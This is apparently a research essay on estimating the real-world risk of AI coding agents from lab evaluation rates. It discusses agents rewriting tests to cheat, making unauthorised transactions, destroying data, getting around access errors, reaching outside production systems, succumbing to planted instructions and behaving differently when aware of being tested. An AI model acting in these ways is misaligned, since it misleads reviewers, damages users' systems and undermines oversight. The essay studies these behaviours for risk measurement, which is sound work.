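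A rewritten test misleads someone about whether the code works, but it destroys nothing by itself. The harm depends on what the code does and whether a reviewer notices before release. If we gave each laboratory cheat the severity of a deleted database, 200 hours, infeasible tasks would account for 300,000 lost hours per million sessions, or 97% of the total. To justify that severity, we would need to know how often an agent that cheats also destroys data, and the impossible-task benchmarks don't measure this.

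Cheating may still be a warning sign. OpenAI considers deception of users a plausible proxy for a model's tendency to put finishing the task above other safety considerations. Cheating is therefore a reason to look for more serious harm in the same model, but the estimate should count only harm that has happened. Some cheats are also harmful in themselves, for example if the test protected a payment system, and those should have a separate, higher severity.

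Laboratories could help by reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm. OpenAI does this for workplace tasks that have ambiguous instructions and complex permissions but can all be solved safely. When the models had no instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 2.9% for destructive actions, and GPT-6 Astra's were 6.8% and 0.0%. These rates are high because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, but a company can still assign a different severity to each kind of harm.

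### From a rate to a year of use

With N independent sessions and a rate p per session, the expected number of events is Np, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The table applies this to hard-to-reverse damage at the rate in the logs of Tang and colleagues, about one case in 1,900 sessions.

| Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
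| 1,000 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 535 | Practically certain |

A developer who uses an agent a few times a week could go a year without seeing such damage, while the company that sells the agent will see it every day. For a product with 13.5 million sessions a week, like GitHub Copilot in Liu and colleagues' study, an event that occurs once in a million sessions happens about 13 times a week.

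Clustering changes the chance of at least one event but not the expected number. Suppose a tenth of customers have ten times the average rate and the rest have a rate of zero. If each customer runs 1,000 sessions, the average is still half a case per customer, but only about 10% of customers have any cases, instead of the 41% that would if all had the same rate.

An agent can do less harm on average than another but have a worse worst case. Suppose agent A causes 1,000 minor harms per million sessions, each wasting two hours, for a total of 2,000 hours. Over the same number of sessions, agent B causes 200 of these minor harms and one disaster that wastes 1,000 hours, for a total of 1,400. A large vendor that can spread losses over many customers should prefer B. A company that runs 500,000 sessions a year and couldn't survive the disaster shouldn't use B without protection, because it would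 have a 39% chance of at least one disaster each year. It could choose A, or use B with backups that the agent can't reach. If those backups prevented the disaster, R would fall only from 201 to 200 harmful sessions per million, so a company that looked only at R would see little reason to pay for them.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that a very low incident rate can still matter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' production systems. That is one in 47,000 runs, which would round to zero in any average over all runs. But another 10,000 runs under the same conditions would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one more such incident, which is a good reason to change the conditions before running them.

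### What developers do with impossible-task scores

Developers now publish several scores for blocked tasks, but they don't weight them by how often such tasks occur. The opening of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement reports a drop from 48% to 0% in going beyond the authorised target. The system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, and states that OpenAI deliberately selected the hardest tasks and that the result doesn't describe normal use. Neither score comes with an estimate of how often real tasks are difficult or impossible, so readers can compare the two models but can't calculate a risk.

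Another test in the card starts just after an agent has met a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. A company could use the 19% if it counted how often its own agents met barriers. If one session in 100 included a barrier, and Astra behaved as it did in the test, about 0.19% of sessions would include an attempt to get around one. For a test in which the search tool is missing, OpenAI states in the text only that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra, and a ratio alone can't be used in the weighted sum.

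The simulation of internal coding tasks gives the card's closest figure to R and needs no weights. Flags at severity 3 or above occurred in 0.063% of tasks for Astra (34 flags) and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol (73 flags). Astra's flags at severity 1 or 2 were more than 200 times as common as its more serious ones, at 13.62%, so the choice of threshold changes the rate far more than the choice of model. Allowing only for sampling error, Astra's rate at severity 3 or above is between about 0.043% and 0.088%. OpenAI treats these results as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of risk for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

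The same card does report cumulative risk for hidden instructions planted by attackers. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar figure for agents that repeatedly meet the same block would be just as useful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its overall conclusions in words, through claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. That separation is sensible because it keeps rare disasters from being hidden in an average. But a reader can't tell how many more blocked tasks, or how much worse behaviour on them, would raise expected harm above "low". Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writing "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe" about how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed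 a risk threshold.

Mowshowitz's outline of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 lists one section on impossible tasks and another on behaviour during pilot use. A count of blocked tasks in the pilot would connect the two. The card also leaves a gap in the evidence on whether laboratory results transfer to real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

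We have found no 2026 system card or risk report in which a developer states how often deployed agents meet blocked or impossible tasks. Developers could estimate this from their logs, and even a rough range would let outsiders use the scores already public.

### A template for reporting a weighted estimate

The template below is short enough for a system card. Its example entries continue the invented case, with each figure marked as measured or assumed.

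| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Product, model, permissions, period and unit | One coding agent with standard permissions, third quarter, per session |
| Harm rule | What counts, and whether failed attempts do | Rule violations and data loss; failed attempts excluded |
| Frequencies | Share of each task type with a range, and its source | Infeasible: 0.5% (0.1–2.5%), assumed |
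| Harm rates | Harmful runs, total runs, number of different tasks, instructions and escalation option | Infeasible: 30 of 100 runs on 50 tasks, no escalation option; range widened to 15–60% |
| Zero counts | An upper bound in place of zero | Hard-to-reverse damage: none in 10,000 logged sessions from 200 users, so below about 0.18% |
| Transfer | Which differences from real use someone has tested | None; effect of test awareness unknown |
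| Deployment risk | R with a range and the method | Median 0.36%, 90% range 0.14–1.1%, by simulation |
| Main source of doubt | The input that widens the range most | Infeasible share; label more sessions next |
| Clustering | The largest user's share of harm, and the logged harm rate without that user | 8% of logged harm; rate falls from 0.30% to 0.28% |
| Severity | Expected harm, with the worst class listed separately | About 11,000 hours per million sessions at central values; hard-to-reverse damage as above |
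| Scale | Sessions per year, expected events, and the chance of at least one serious event | 1 million sessions, 1,400 to 11,000 harmful; serious events can't be ruled out |
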